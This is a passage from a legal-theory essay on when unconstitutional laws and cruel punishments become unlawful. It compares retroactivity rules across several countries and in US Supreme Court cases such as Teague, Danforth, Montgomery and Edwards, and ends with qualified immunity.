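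The comparison with death proves less than Adams wants. English family law distinguishes void marriages from voidable ones. A voidable marriage, such as an unconsummated one, is valid until a court annuls it. A bigamous marriage is void from the beginning. People often still need a court to declare it void, because a registrar has issued a certificate and everyone has treated the couple as married, but the declaration does not end a marriage. So a court's power to "strike down" statutes doesn't show that they were valid beforehand. To tell whether they were, we also need to know whether officials treat unconstitutional statutes like bigamous marriages or like unconsummated ones, and the evidence is mixed. Shuttlesworth could treat an ordinance as void, while officials enforced the Texas abortion law for over a century.

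Adams's first objection is partly about vocabulary. If he reserves the word "valid" for statutes that exist, Waluchow can make his point in other words, perhaps by saying that the statute was constitutionally defective from the start. They would still disagree about whether the moral standard helps determine what the law is, or only what judges ought to do about it.

### A valid statute and an unlawful sentence

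On either answer, Louisiana could have acted unlawfully in 1969, even if its murder statute was valid. Adams himself writes of "unlawful but valid legislation". Similarly, in company law, a director who signs a contract that the company's own rules forbid usually binds the company and also breaches his duty to it.

An Alabama case shows how natural it is to say both that a law is still on the books and that an official acts unlawfully by following it. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Alabama had a similar ban that no court had yet struck down. In 1970 a probate judge in Calhoun County relied on it to refuse a marriage licence to a white soldier and a black woman, and the federal government had to sue. On the blank-paper view, no law supported his refusal, while on Adams's view a valid statute did, but the Constitution required him not to follow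 it. Few lawyers would say that he acted lawfully. The ban stayed in the text of Alabama's constitution until voters removed it in 2000.

British law deliberately separates whether a statute is valid from whether it violates human rights. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court that cannot read a statute compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights may issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force. In December 2004 the House of Lords made such a declaration about a law that allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The law remained valid, and the government went on holding several of the men, lawfully under British law, for about three more months until Parliament replaced it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that the detention had nevertheless breached Britain's legal duty to respect the right to liberty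 of most of the applicants, and awarded them damages.

### Countries that had to choose a date

Constitutional courts have to answer these questions because taxpayers seek refunds and prisoners seek release. Several countries have therefore adopted express rules on how a ruling affects the period before it.

Austria adopted Kelsen's view. Under Article 140 of its constitution, the Constitutional Court annuls an unconstitutional statute for the future and may delay the annulment by up to 18 months. Unless the Court orders otherwise, courts keep applying the old statute to events that took place before the annulment. The parties to the case that led to the ruling benefit at once, an exception Austrian lawyers call the catcher's premium. In December 2017 the Court held that limiting marriage to couples of different sexes was discriminatory, and it annulled the restriction from the end of 2018.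 The couples who had brought the case could marry sooner, but registrars had to keep turning away other same-sex couples until the annulment took effect.

Germany applies the opposite principle. Under section 78 of the Federal Constitutional Court Act, the Federal Constitutional Court declares void a law that conflicts with the constitution, and German lawyers understand such a law to have been void since the conflict arose. In 2020 the Court held that a 2015 ban on organised help with suicide violated a right to a self-determined death, which it derived partly from human dignity. It declared the ban void, so in law nobody had committed the offence between 2015 and 2020.

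But section 79 limits the consequences. Someone with a final criminal conviction under a void law may ask for a new trial. Other final decisions stand, although the winner can no longer enforce them. A family that paid a tax under a void law and missed the deadline to appeal does not get its money back, but a family that has not yet paid can refuse. An ordinary German judge may not ignore a recent statute that she thinks is unconstitutional and must refer it to the Constitutional Court. The Court can also declare a law incompatible with the constitution rather than void, and keep it in force for a time. It did so in 2011 with the rules on preventive detention, which allow the state to hold dangerous offenders after they have served their sentences. Those rules stayed in force, under stricter conditions, until the end of May 2013.

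South Africa has the clearest judicial statement that a law can be invalid before anyone rules on it. In *Ferreira v Levin* (1995), the Constitutional Court considered a rule that forced people to answer questions about a failed company even when the answers incriminated them, and allowed prosecutors to use those answers at trial. Justice Laurie Ackermann wrote that a law inconsistent with the interim constitution, which took effect on 27 April 1994, became invalid the moment the relevant provisions came into force. He added that a court might settle the dispute only years later, but this "does not affect the objective nature of the invalidity".

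The same reasoning applies to punishment. In June 1995 the Court held that the death penalty for murder was cruel, inhuman or degrading, when more than 300 people were under sentence of death. On Ackermann's theory, the penalty had already been invalid for 13 months. The hangings of the 1980s were surely no less cruel, but they did not breach such a clause because South Africa did not have one then.

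Under section 172 of the final constitution, adopted in 1996, a court *must* declare any "law or conduct" inconsistent with it invalid, which covers a beating in a cell as well as a statute. The court *may* then make any just and equitable order, including one that limits the declaration's effect on the past or suspends it while the legislature repairs the law. In 1995, under similar powers in the interim constitution, the judges struck down a rule that made defendants prove that certain confessions were involuntary, but only for trials that had begun since 27 April 1994 and had not yet reached a verdict. In 1998 they held the crime of sodomy invalid from 27 April 1994 and allowed men convicted of private, consensual acts since that date to apply to appeal late.

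### The prisoner and the law that did not exist

Ireland's courts also say that an unconstitutional law is void from the start. *The Effect of a Finding That Legislation is Unconstitutional* sets out the rule that a conflicting statute passed after the 1937 constitution was never law, and an older one stopped being law when the constitution was adopted. In 2006 a prisoner asked the judges to apply this rule literally.

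The Supreme Court of Ireland's *A v Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006) concerned a prisoner, known as A, who had pleaded guilty in June 2004 to having sex with a girl under the age of consent and was serving three years. The offence came from a 1935 act that allowed no defence of reasonable mistake about the girl's age. On 23 May 2006, in another man's case, the Supreme Court held the provision unconstitutional for that reason. Three days later A applied for release. His lawyer argued that the provision had not been law since 1937, so A was in prison for an offence that did not exist. The High Court freed him on 30 May. On 2 June, after a public outcry, the Supreme Court ordered his arrest so that he could finish the sentence.

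A had never claimed to have mistaken the girl's age, so the defect in the act had done him no harm. But the judges did not rely only on that. In *A v The Governor of Arbour Hill Prison*, Chief Justice John Murray wrote that no legal system reopens every finished case when a court clarifies the law, and that doing so would make one "uncertain, incoherent and dysfunctional". He allowed exceptions where leaving a verdict in place would be fundamentally unfair. As The Irish Times reported in *Society requires that convictions and sentences which were lawful when decided*, the court distinguished between declaring a law unconstitutional and applying the declaration to the past.

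Magill's *A bad day for justice, a bad day for the Supreme Court* objected that the judges had called the law "null and void" and then found it legal to imprison people under it. That is a fair complaint if the nullity is literal. The judges' best answer is a point Justice Séamus Henchy made in the 1970s, that a court's order can be binding even when the proceedings rested on an unconstitutional statute. On that view, A was imprisoned under a judgment that was valid until a court set it aside, not directly under the act of 1935. American judges made the same distinction between the ordinance and the court order in Birmingham. This explains why the prison governor could lawfully hold A, but not how the trial court could lawfully have convicted him in 2004, and on the blank-paper view the conviction was unlawful.

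### Canada's admission

Canadian courts traditionally began from the theory of the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who held that judges discover the law and do not make it. Under this theory, a declaration that a statute is unconstitutional is always fully retroactive. The Constitution Act of 1982 makes inconsistent laws "of no force or effect", which is consistent with this theory. But in 1985 the Supreme Court found that Manitoba had unconstitutionally enacted its statutes only in English for most of a century. It held the statutes invalid but gave them temporary effect until the province could translate them, because Manitoba would otherwise have had hardly any law.

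The Supreme Court of Canada openly departed from Blackstone in *Hislop et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2007). In 2000 Parliament had extended survivors' pensions to same-sex partners, but only if the death occurred in 1998 or later. The judges held that this cut-off violated the Charter's guarantee of equality, which had been in force since 17 April 1985. Survivors of partners who died after that date could therefore claim a pension. They could claim at most 12 months of arrears, like any other widow or widower who applied late, rather than all the money they would have received since the death.

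The majority said it was "developing new law within the broad confines of the Constitution", not declaring the law as it had stood in 1985. Until 1999 the Court's own decisions had not required equal benefits for same-sex couples. The majority held that when the law has changed substantially, judges may limit a remedy for the past after weighing the government's reasonable reliance on the old law, its good faith, fairness to the people affected, and Parliament's role in deciding how to spend public money. According to *The Court's Mulligan* (Baker, 2019), Justice Michel Bastarache accused his colleagues of confusing a change in judges' interpretation with a change in the law itself. Colvin made the same accusation in Georgia 16 years later.

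Of the cases in these countries, *Hislop* comes closest to supporting exclusive positivism, because a country's highest court said that it had made law under a moral clause. But the majority did not say that excluding same-sex partners had been constitutional in 1985. If the exclusion had been constitutional then, there would have been little reason to give a pension to someone whose partner died in 1986.

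Canada also treats liability separately from validity. Law360's *No absolute immunity for government from lawsuits over unconstitutional legislation* describes a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that the state can owe damages for passing a clearly unconstitutional law. So a legislature can commit a legal wrong by enacting a statute, even though officials must apply it until a court strikes it down.

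### What a date can settle

On Hart's account, the practice of officials determines what counts as law, so these rules are evidence of what the law is. Inclusive positivism claims only that a legal system *can* make moral standards a test of its law, so one real example would be enough to establish it. *Ferreira* seems to be one, because South Africa's highest court held there that a law's unfairness had already made it invalid 19 months before any judge with authority on the point said so.

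An exclusive positivist can read the same rule as an instruction to judges to treat a law they have found unconstitutional as though it had been invalid since 1994. Ehrenberg takes this view of laws that courts call void from the beginning. The power to suspend a declaration of invalidity gives the reading some support, since judges could hardly keep a law in force if it did not exist. So does Ackermann's acknowledgement that people who ignore an unconstitutional statute may not always do so with impunity. But the reading fits poorly with his statement that the invalidity did not depend on the ruling, and I would not expect South African lawyers to recognise it as their country's law.

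Austria's rule has the reverse limitation. It establishes that a statute binds people until the Court annuls it, but not whether the legislature had already breached the constitution, though the Court can annul a statute only because it finds a breach. If Austria amended its constitution to adopt the German rule, some people would get a new trial and others could refuse to pay a tax. The amendment could not change how discriminatory it was to turn a couple away from a registry office in 2010.

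### Torture in Bobigny

The European Court of Human Rights cannot strike down a statute, so it does not need a theory of when laws are valid. It decides whether a state breached the European Convention, and Article 3 of the Convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. French police arrested Ahmed Selmouni on suspicion of drug trafficking in November 1991 and questioned him for several days at Bobigny, near Paris. Officers beat him repeatedly, dragged him by the hair, made him run along a corridor while they tripped him, urinated on him and threatened him with a blowlamp. Doctors recorded his injuries.

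In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the beatings of Selmouni in 1991 were torture or the lesser wrong of inhuman treatment. In 1978 it had set a high threshold for torture, holding that five methods the British used on detainees in Northern Ireland in 1971, including hooding, loud noise and lack of sleep, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 the judges wrote that acts they had once classed as inhuman "could be classified differently in future", because the protection of human rights required an increasingly high standard. They applied the stricter standard to the beatings and held unanimously that France had tortured Selmouni.

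Article 3 forbids both kinds of treatment absolutely, so the officers' conduct was unlawful in 1991 under either standard, and only its classification depended on the later one. *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013) is closer to Montgomery's case. Three murderers were serving whole-life sentences, and the Court held that a life sentence with no prospect of release and no possibility of review violates Article 3. It also held that the breach occurs when a court imposes the sentence, so a prisoner need not serve many years before challenging it. One of the three men had been in prison since the 1980s, long before the Court had established this in any decision.

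The Court is much more cautious about cases it has finished. In 1979 it held that Belgian inheritance law discriminated against children born outside marriage, but it excused Belgium from reopening estates settled before the judgment. In 2018 it refused Ireland's request to revise the 1978 ruling on the five methods, explaining that revision is not a way to apply later case law to an old judgment. The 1978 finding that British soldiers did not torture the men they hooded in 1971 therefore still stands.

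## How the US Supreme Court treats violations that predate its ruling

American judges inherited the declaratory theory that Canada's Supreme Court gave up in 2007. Blackstone said in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that judges were to "maintain and expound" the old law. When they find that an earlier decision was absurd or unjust, he wrote, they declare "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was not law". If he was right, and *Roper* was correct to reject *Stanford v. Kentucky*, then *Stanford* was never law and the 19 executions between the two decisions were unlawful.

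Blackstone was writing about the English common law, which he took to consist of established customs. His theory that judges declare existing law is plausible there, because a custom exists before any judge describes it. It is less obviously plausible for the constitutional word "cruel". Blackstone also wrote that once judges have solemnly settled an undecided question, what "before was uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" becomes a permanent rule. This sounds closer to Raz's view than to the view Blackstone is known for, that every legal question already has an answer.

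Austin dismissed the theory as a "childish fiction" in which nobody made the common law, it has existed from eternity, and judges merely announce it from time to time. Since he thought that all law comes from human acts, he counted judges among the people who make it. But even judges who agreed with him usually applied their decisions to the past. In 1910 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that judicial decisions had applied to the past "for near a thousand years".

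### Retroactivity as a choice

The US Supreme Court considered the dispute between Blackstone and Austin in a burglary case. Louisiana police arrested Victor Linkletter, took his keys, and searched his home and business without a warrant. A court convicted him in 1959, and his appeal failed in 1960. In June 1961 the justices held in *Mapp v. Ohio* that state courts must exclude evidence that police seize in violation of the Fourth Amendment, and Linkletter asked for the ruling to apply to his case.

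In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), Justice Tom Clark summarised both theories. Blackstone considered an overruled decision a failure to discover the law. On Clark's reading, Austin thought such a decision was wrong but remained "an existing juridical fact until overruled", so courts should not reopen cases already finished under it. Clark found support for Austin in an 1863 decision that protected people who had bought municipal bonds before Iowa's highest court changed its mind about whether cities could issue them. The Court concluded that the Constitution "neither prohibits nor requires retrospective effect", so judges should weigh the history, purpose and effect of each new rule. It reasoned that the purpose of excluding evidence was to deter illegal searches, and that freeing Linkletter could not deter a search that had already happened.

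*Linkletter* is poor evidence about whether conduct was unlawful before a ruling, even though choosing the date on which a rule starts to apply resembles lawmaking. The illegality of the searches did not depend on *Mapp*. The Court had held in 1949 that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches bound the states, and the federal appeals court had found the searches of Linkletter's property unlawful. *Mapp* added a remedy. Clark's opinion shows that judges may choose who gets a remedy, which is a much smaller claim than Austin's.

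The approach soon produced results that were hard to defend. Police had searched Dollree Mapp's house before they searched Linkletter's, yet she went free and he stayed in prison because his appeals had ended sooner. In 1966 the Court limited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them, to trials that began after the decision, except for Ernesto Miranda and the defendants whose appeals it had chosen to hear with his. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected to "fishing one case from the stream of appellate review", announcing a rule in it and not applying that rule to similar cases, which amounts to legislating.

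*Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987) adopted Harlan's solution for cases on direct review, meaning those whose ordinary appeals have not run out. A Kentucky prosecutor had removed four of the five black people in the pool of possible jurors for Randall Griffith's trial. While Griffith's case was pending, the Court held in *Batson v. Kentucky* that prosecutors may not exclude jurors because of their race. The justices ruled that Griffith must benefit, and that every state and federal court must apply a new constitutional rule to all criminal cases that are not yet final. In 1986 they had refused to apply *Batson* to a prisoner whose appeals were over. After *Griffith*, whether a new rule applied depended on how far the case had got when the Court announced the rule, regardless of when the prosecutor had acted.

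### What makes a rule "new"

A prisoner whose appeals have ended can still petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to examine whether the state may lawfully hold him. Lawyers call this collateral review. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor set out the rule for such review in federal courts. An all-white jury in Illinois had convicted Frank Teague, a black man, after the prosecutor used all ten of his challenges to remove black people. Teague argued that the jury itself, not only the pool it was drawn from, had to represent the community.

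In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), O'Connor, writing for four justices on this point, said that a federal court generally may not use a new rule to overturn a final conviction. She defined a rule as new if the precedents in force when the conviction became final did not dictate it. She allowed two exceptions, for rules that put certain conduct beyond the state's power to punish and for "watershed" rules of procedure, without which a trial would be fundamentally unfair. Four months later, in *Penry v. Lynaugh*, the Court extended the first exception to rules that forbid a kind of punishment for a class of offenders.

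She also held that a court should ask whether a rule would be new before asking whether it was correct. Teague could not have benefited from his proposed rule, so he lost, and the justices did not decide whether the Constitution contained the rule or whether his jury had been unlawful.

Later decisions broadened the definition of a new rule to include any rule that was not "apparent to all reasonable jurists" when the conviction became final. By that test, almost every first ruling under a moral clause is new, because the cases that reach the highest court raise questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree. This fits well with the exclusive positivist's view that the law on such questions is unsettled until a court rules. However, the test concerns what lawyers could have known from the precedents, and an inclusive positivist can reply that the law may contain things lawyers do not know.

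### Either it was unconstitutional or it was not

The same argument arose over tax refunds. In 1987 the Court struck down flat taxes that Pennsylvania charged on trucks, because they burdened trade between states. Truckers were already suing Arkansas over a similar tax, and the Court had to decide whether they could recover what they had paid before the 1987 ruling. In *American Trucking Assns., Inc. v. Smith* (1990), four justices thought the ruling did not apply to earlier years. Four others thought the tax had been invalid all along and that whether to refund it was a separate question.

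Justice Antonin Scalia cast the deciding vote. He agreed with the four dissenters that judicial decisions declare what the law already is, but he voted against the truckers because he thought the Pennsylvania decision was wrong. To hold a law unconstitutional, he wrote, is "not to announce that we forbid it, but that the Constitution forbids it". In his view, enforcing the tax before 1987 was therefore either constitutional or unconstitutional. If it was unconstitutional, so was enforcing every identical tax, whatever the date. If it was constitutional, the Court had made a mistake in 1987, and there was nothing to "apply" to anyone.

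Scalia gives two reasons for his view. The first is that courts may override elected legislatures only because the Constitution already does so, and a court that merely disliked a tax would have no business striking it down. This gives judges a reason to want the declaratory theory to be true, but it doesn't show that it is. Exclusive positivists can also justify judicial review, by saying that the Constitution gives judges the power to make such rules. Scalia's second reason is that the Constitution "does not change from year to year". Anyone who accepts this has to accept his either-or, as Justice Colvin later did in Georgia, but a judge who applies evolving standards of decency need not.

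In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), a majority adopted much of Scalia's conclusion for civil cases. The Court had held in 1989 that a state may not tax federal pensions while exempting its own retired employees. Virginia had done this, and federal retirees claimed refunds for 1985 to 1988. In *Harper*, the Court held that once it has applied a rule to the parties before it, all courts must apply that rule in every case still open, including to events that predate the ruling. It left the form of relief to Virginia, whose highest court ordered refunds in 1995.

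So Virginia's tax was unlawful in 1985, four years before anyone with final authority said so, and the state had to pay. But exclusive positivists can accept this, because a court can tell whether a state taxes two groups of pensioners differently without making a moral judgment. The tax cases show that American judges are used to the idea that a violation can precede the ruling, but they don't settle whether the same is true of cruelty.

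### Stephen Danforth's videotape

The fullest statement of the view that a violation can precede the ruling comes from a case about procedure, that of Stephen Danforth. A Minnesota jury convicted him in 1996 of sexually abusing a six-year-old. The child did not testify, but the jury watched a videotaped interview. In 2004, after Danforth's appeals had ended, the Court reinterpreted defendants' Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. *Crawford v. Washington* overruled the test that had let judges admit out-of-court statements that seemed reliable. Minnesota's courts refused to apply *Crawford* to Danforth because they thought *Teague* required them to refuse.

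In *Danforth v. Minnesota* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that state courts may give prisoners more relief than *Teague* requires. Justice John Paul Stevens considered the word "retroactivity" misleading because it suggests that a right begins on the day the Court announces it. He wrote that a new rule comes from the Constitution, not from any judicial power to create law, so the right "necessarily pre-exists our articulation of the new rule". When the Court calls a rule non-retroactive, it decides only that a person whose right the state violated earlier will not get the relief he wants. Stevens suggested in a footnote that "redressability" would be a better word, but thought it was too late to change the vocabulary.

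Stevens also argued that denying a defendant the benefit of a new rule does not mean his trial was lawful. Suppose two states try two men in the same month of 2002 and convict both on taped statements. One state's courts reject the first man's appeal within a year, but the second man's appeal is still open when the Court decides *Crawford*. Under *Griffith*, the second man benefits from the ruling, while the first does not because his case is closed. If that meant the first trial had been lawful, its lawfulness would depend on the speed of the appeal courts. Stevens found that absurd, and it is hard to disagree. An exclusive positivist has to say that both trials took place under the law before *Crawford*, and that the Court later applied its new rule retroactively to only one of them. This is possible, since legislatures draw similarly arbitrary lines in tax reforms. But judges would need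 a good reason to want a rule that treats only one of two identical trials as a violation.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought that Stevens had misunderstood the question. He argued that because everyone agrees courts need not apply every ruling to finished cases, courts must be choosing between old law and new law. If the choice concerns federal law, he thought, the Supreme Court should make it for the whole country. Otherwise, of two people with the same claim about the same kind of trial, "one may be executed while the other is set free". Roberts was right that this outcome is strange, but a court can refuse to apply a ruling without choosing the old law over the new. For example, a judge who rejects a creditor's suit because it was filed too late isn't applying an older law under which nobody owed the money.

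The decision did not help Danforth, because Minnesota's highest court, though now free to depart from *Teague*, chose in 2009 to keep following it. Even if the videotape violated his right to confront the child, no court would give him a remedy.

*Danforth* gives weaker support for moral clauses than its wording suggests. Stevens wrote in general terms that the right pre-exists the ruling, but the case involved the right of confrontation, which the *Crawford* majority had interpreted by its meaning in 1791. It is natural to say that a right with a fixed historical meaning existed before the justices described it correctly. Stevens did not have to consider a right whose content might change.

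### "No grandfather clause"

In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a new rule under a moral clause applied to a sentence that was already final. The rule in *Miller v. Alabama* was plainly new, and if it was procedural, Louisiana could refuse to apply it to Henry Montgomery's sentence, which became final in 1970. The Court held, six to three, that the rule was substantive, and that the Constitution requires state courts to apply substantive rules to old cases if they hear such claims at all.

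Justice Anthony Kennedy explained the difference in terms of how a mistake affects the result. If a court uses a defective procedure, the verdict may still be accurate, and the state may still be entitled to hold the prisoner. But if the Constitution puts a punishment beyond the state's power, no procedure could have made the sentence valid. Such a sentence is "by definition, unlawful", and a court has no authority to leave it in place, whether it became final before or after the ruling, because there is "no grandfather clause" for punishments the Constitution forbids.

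*Miller* had left judges free to impose life without parole after a hearing, so Kennedy had to explain why its rule was substantive. He read it as forbidding the sentence for all juveniles except the rare ones whose crimes reflect "irreparable corruption", with the hearing serving only to identify them. On this reading, Louisiana may have had no power to sentence Montgomery as it did in 1969, and the violation would not depend on *Miller* having been decided.

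This is the strongest support the justices have given the claim that a cruel punishment is unlawful before a court says so. It isn't quite conclusive, because Kennedy sometimes wrote as if *Miller* had changed the law. He said that before the decision every juvenile convicted of homicide "could be sentenced to life without parole", and that a substantive rule is one that has "eliminated" a state's power. His conclusion also didn't require the sentence to have been unlawful in 1969. Louisiana was still holding Montgomery in 2016, so the Court could have ruled that the state must stop enforcing a punishment that had become unconstitutional while he served it. Kennedy relied instead on the old doctrine that a sentence under an unconstitutional law is void, and didn't say when standards of decency had changed.

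Scalia used that silence in his dissent. By the Court's own test, he wrote, the state had the power to punish Montgomery as it did in 1969, when it could even have sentenced him to death. He insisted that there is a grandfather clause, "one we have called finality", under which the Constitution does not require states to revise punishments that were lawful when courts imposed them. In response to the majority's appeal to the supremacy of federal law over state law, he asked whether the old or the new federal law was supreme.

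In 1990 Scalia had ridiculed the idea that a constitutional ruling creates new law, and in 2008 he had joined Stevens's opinion, but his position in 2016 is more consistent than it looks. He thought that *Miller* was wrong, so on his own view of the Constitution Montgomery's sentence was never unlawful. He also thought that the sentence was lawful under the majority's evolving standards when the judge imposed it in 1969. That argument assumes that the standards of 1969 permitted what everyone then did, which Kennedy never accepted. As Waluchow's account of a community's commitments suggests, a society can have standards that its practices don't meet.

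Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on another ground. Quoting *Danforth*, he said the issue was not whether prisoners like Montgomery had a right in the past not to receive such a sentence, but "how, when, and in what forum" they could enforce it. In his view, nothing in the Constitution requires a state to reopen a final sentence, even an unconstitutional one. Kennedy had relied on an 1880 decision that a conviction under an unconstitutional law is void. Thomas replied that the Court stopped hearing habeas petitions making that claim once Congress gave federal defendants a right of appeal, which it could not have done if the Constitution required judges to set aside void convictions.

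Montgomery won the chance of parole. Louisiana released him in November 2021, when he was 75.

### Two decisions in 2021

By then the Court had weakened the reasoning that freed him. Brett Jones was 15 when he stabbed his grandfather to death in Mississippi in 2004, and he received an automatic sentence of life without parole. After *Miller*, a judge held a new hearing, considered his youth and imposed the same sentence. Jones argued that the judge first had to find him permanently incorrigible. This seems to follow if *Miller* forbids the sentence for all other juvenile offenders. Markham (2021) likewise writes in *Case Summary* that it would make sense for someone to decide which kind of offender the defendant is.

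In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), six justices rejected the argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a sentencing system that gives the judge discretion is "constitutionally sufficient". He left *Miller* retroactive, but added in a footnote that courts should not use *Montgomery* as a guide when deciding whether other rules are substantive. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the majority had turned *Miller* into a rule of procedure while still calling it substantive. Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the result, thought the Court should have admitted that *Montgomery* was "demonstrably erroneous", according to the ABA Journal's *Juvenile can get life without parole for murder*.

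*Jones* changes what was unlawful about Montgomery's sentence, but perhaps not the conclusion that something was. On Kennedy's view, the sentence itself was unlawful, at least if Montgomery was not irreparably corrupt. On Kavanaugh's view, the violation was that life without parole was mandatory in 1969, and a judge who had considered Montgomery's youth could lawfully have imposed it. On both views, Louisiana failed to do something the Eighth Amendment required.

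Sotomayor's figures show how much depends on which of them was right. Mississippi, which required judges only to consider the offender's youth, reimposed life without parole in more than a quarter of its resentencing hearings. Pennsylvania, which required the state to prove that the offender could never be rehabilitated, reimposed it in fewer than 2 per cent. Differences between the young killers in the two states surely don't explain that gap. If Kennedy's account is correct, many old Mississippi sentences that were unlawful from the start remain in force.

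A month after *Jones*, the Court refused relief to Thedrick Edwards, although the violation in his case was much clearer. Edwards is serving life without parole in Louisiana for armed robbery, kidnapping and rape. The jury voted 11 to 1 on some charges and 10 to 2 on the others, as state law then allowed. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court had held that the Constitution requires unanimous verdicts for serious offences, rejecting a 1972 decision to the contrary. According to the ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules*, as many as 1,500 Louisiana prisoners who had run out of appeals were in a similar position.

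Edwards argued that *Ramos* could not be a new rule because it rested on the original meaning of the Constitution. Kavanaugh (2021), in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, answered that what the Constitution requires and whether a rule is new are separate questions. The Constitution's text and history do require unanimity, but the rule was new because reasonable judges had relied on the 1972 decision to think otherwise. Kavanaugh also pointed to the burden of retrials, since witnesses might have died and rape victims would have to testify again 15 years later. He then abolished the exception for watershed rules of procedure, because no rule had met its conditions in the 32 years since *Teague*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that prisoners whom juries convicted under unfair and unreliable rules would be "left without recourse in federal courts", as the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Limits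 Relief for People Who Were Wrongly Convicted* reports.

Kavanaugh's answer gives the clearest evidence of what "new" means in these cases. If text and history require unanimous juries, they required them when Louisiana tried Edwards, and the rule is new only in that courts had failed to recognise it. Yet the same opinion quotes O'Connor's phrase about rules "not in existence at the time a conviction became final". The justices describe new rules in both ways, sometimes within a few pages, and don't seem to see a conflict.

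State courts can still go further, as *Danforth* allows. In 2022 Oregon's highest court granted new trials to prisoners convicted by divided juries, while Louisiana's refused to. State courts also apply moral clauses in their own constitutions. Michigan's constitution bans "cruel or unusual" punishment, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that this rules out automatic life without parole for 18-year-olds. In *People v. Poole* (2025) it applied that ruling to prisoners whose appeals had already ended, and in the same year it extended the ban on these sentences to offenders aged 19 and 20. A prisoner's chance of a remedy for the same past violation therefore depends a good deal on the state where he committed his crime.

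### How each camp reads the record

An exclusive positivist can explain why judges talk as if the law existed before they ruled. The clause gives judges a directed power, with a duty to reason from the Constitution, so they naturally attribute the result to the Constitution. Stevens's statement that the Constitution is the source of a new rule is true on this account, since the Constitution is the source of the power to make the rule. Judges also have a motive for talking this way. Scalia said openly that only the declaratory view could justify striking down the work of elected legislatures, and a court that needs the public's acceptance will not advertise that it makes law. Finally, *Griffith* and *Harper* require courts to apply a ruling to earlier events, so judges will often describe a new law in the past tense, as if it had already been in force.

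The explanation works better for people who win than for people like Edwards, because the Court's theory implies that the state violated their rights even though federal courts will treat their convictions as valid. If "the state acted unlawfully" only meant "treat the state as having acted unlawfully", nobody would have a reason to say it about a prisoner for whom it changes nothing. An exclusive positivist can reply that it leaves a state such as Oregon free to reopen the case, but a state could do that without any theory about when rights begin, as Roberts accepted for rights that come from the state's own law. Stevens made a point of saying that the violation had happened, and the simplest explanation is that he believed it.

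An inclusive positivist has to explain the Court's refusals to reopen old cases, but the law often refuses relief in comparable ways. When the time for suing over a debt runs out, it remains true that the debtor owed the money. The justices' reasons in *Teague* and *Edwards* concern lost evidence, the expense of retrials, respect for state courts and the suffering of victims. These are reasons not to reopen a case, but they don't suggest that the trial was lawful. The definition of a new rule also fits this explanation. It protects state judges who followed the law as reasonable people then understood it, which makes sense if such judges can be wrong without being at fault.

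*Linkletter* is harder for inclusive positivists to explain, because Clark said that the Constitution left the justices free to choose whether a new rule applied to the past. For two decades they chose starting dates, sometimes denying a new rule even to people who had not yet been tried when it was announced, because the police had acted earlier. If officials' practice determines the law, as Hart thought, American practice in those years came close to treating first rulings as legislation. An inclusive positivist can reply that the justices were choosing dates for remedies, as they were in *Linkletter* itself, and that they abandoned the method in *Griffith* because it violated "basic norms of constitutional adjudication". The practice that replaced it fits much better with the view that conduct can be unlawful before a court says so.

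The refusals therefore weaken the claim about 1970 less than they appear to, and the Court's language gives it limited support. Most of the cases concern taxes, juries and witnesses, where a positivist of either kind can say that the breach came before the ruling. Only *Montgomery* clearly applies this idea to a contested moral judgment, in which the justices condemned a punishment for the first time. Six justices called such a sentence void, but five years later a differently composed majority kept the result and told other courts not to follow the reasoning.

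## How courts treat officials who acted before the ruling

Montgomery and Edwards asked courts to undo a sentence, but a prisoner whom guards have mistreated usually wants money. A federal statute of 1871, now called section 1983, lets him sue people who use state power to violate his constitutional rights. The US Supreme Court has read the statute as allowing no damages against a state, so he has to seek them from individual guards. The Court has also given guards a defence that is not in the statute, called qualified immunity. A judge can therefore hold that a guard punished a prisoner cruelly but does not owe him damages.

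### Two questions about one act

The modern test comes from a suit against two of President Richard Nixon's aides. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst who had told Congress about cost overruns on a transport plane, lost his job in 1970 and blamed the White House. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), Justice Lewis Powell held that officials who exercise discretion generally owe no damages unless they violate a "clearly established" right that a reasonable official would have known about. Until then, an official who acted maliciously could lose this protection. Powell dropped that condition because it took a trial to find out what an official had been thinking. Judges now ask whether the official violated a right and whether that right was clearly established when he acted.

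An official can win on the second question even if the right existed in law at the time. In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant, looking for a bank robber who wasn't there. The law already required probable cause and an emergency for such a search. The Supreme Court held that the agent would still be immune if a reasonable officer could have believed that the search complied with the Fourth Amendment, "even though it actually did not".

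From 2001 judges had to decide whether an official had violated the Constitution before deciding whether the official was immune, so that cases would keep producing decisions about what the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009). An informant in Utah had bought methamphetamine in Afton Callahan's trailer home, and police then entered without a warrant. Several courts elsewhere had approved such entries, reasoning that someone who lets in an undercover agent also consents to the police entering after him. The justices held unanimously that the officers were immune, because it would be unfair to make them pay damages for "picking the losing side" of a question on which judges disagreed. They did not decide whether the entry was lawful.

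Justice Samuel Alito gave practical reasons for letting judges grant immunity without first deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. Deciding that question can take a lot of work without affecting the result, and the lawyers may have argued it badly. If a court finds that an official violated the Constitution but grants him immunity, he has won his case, so he may be unable to appeal the finding.

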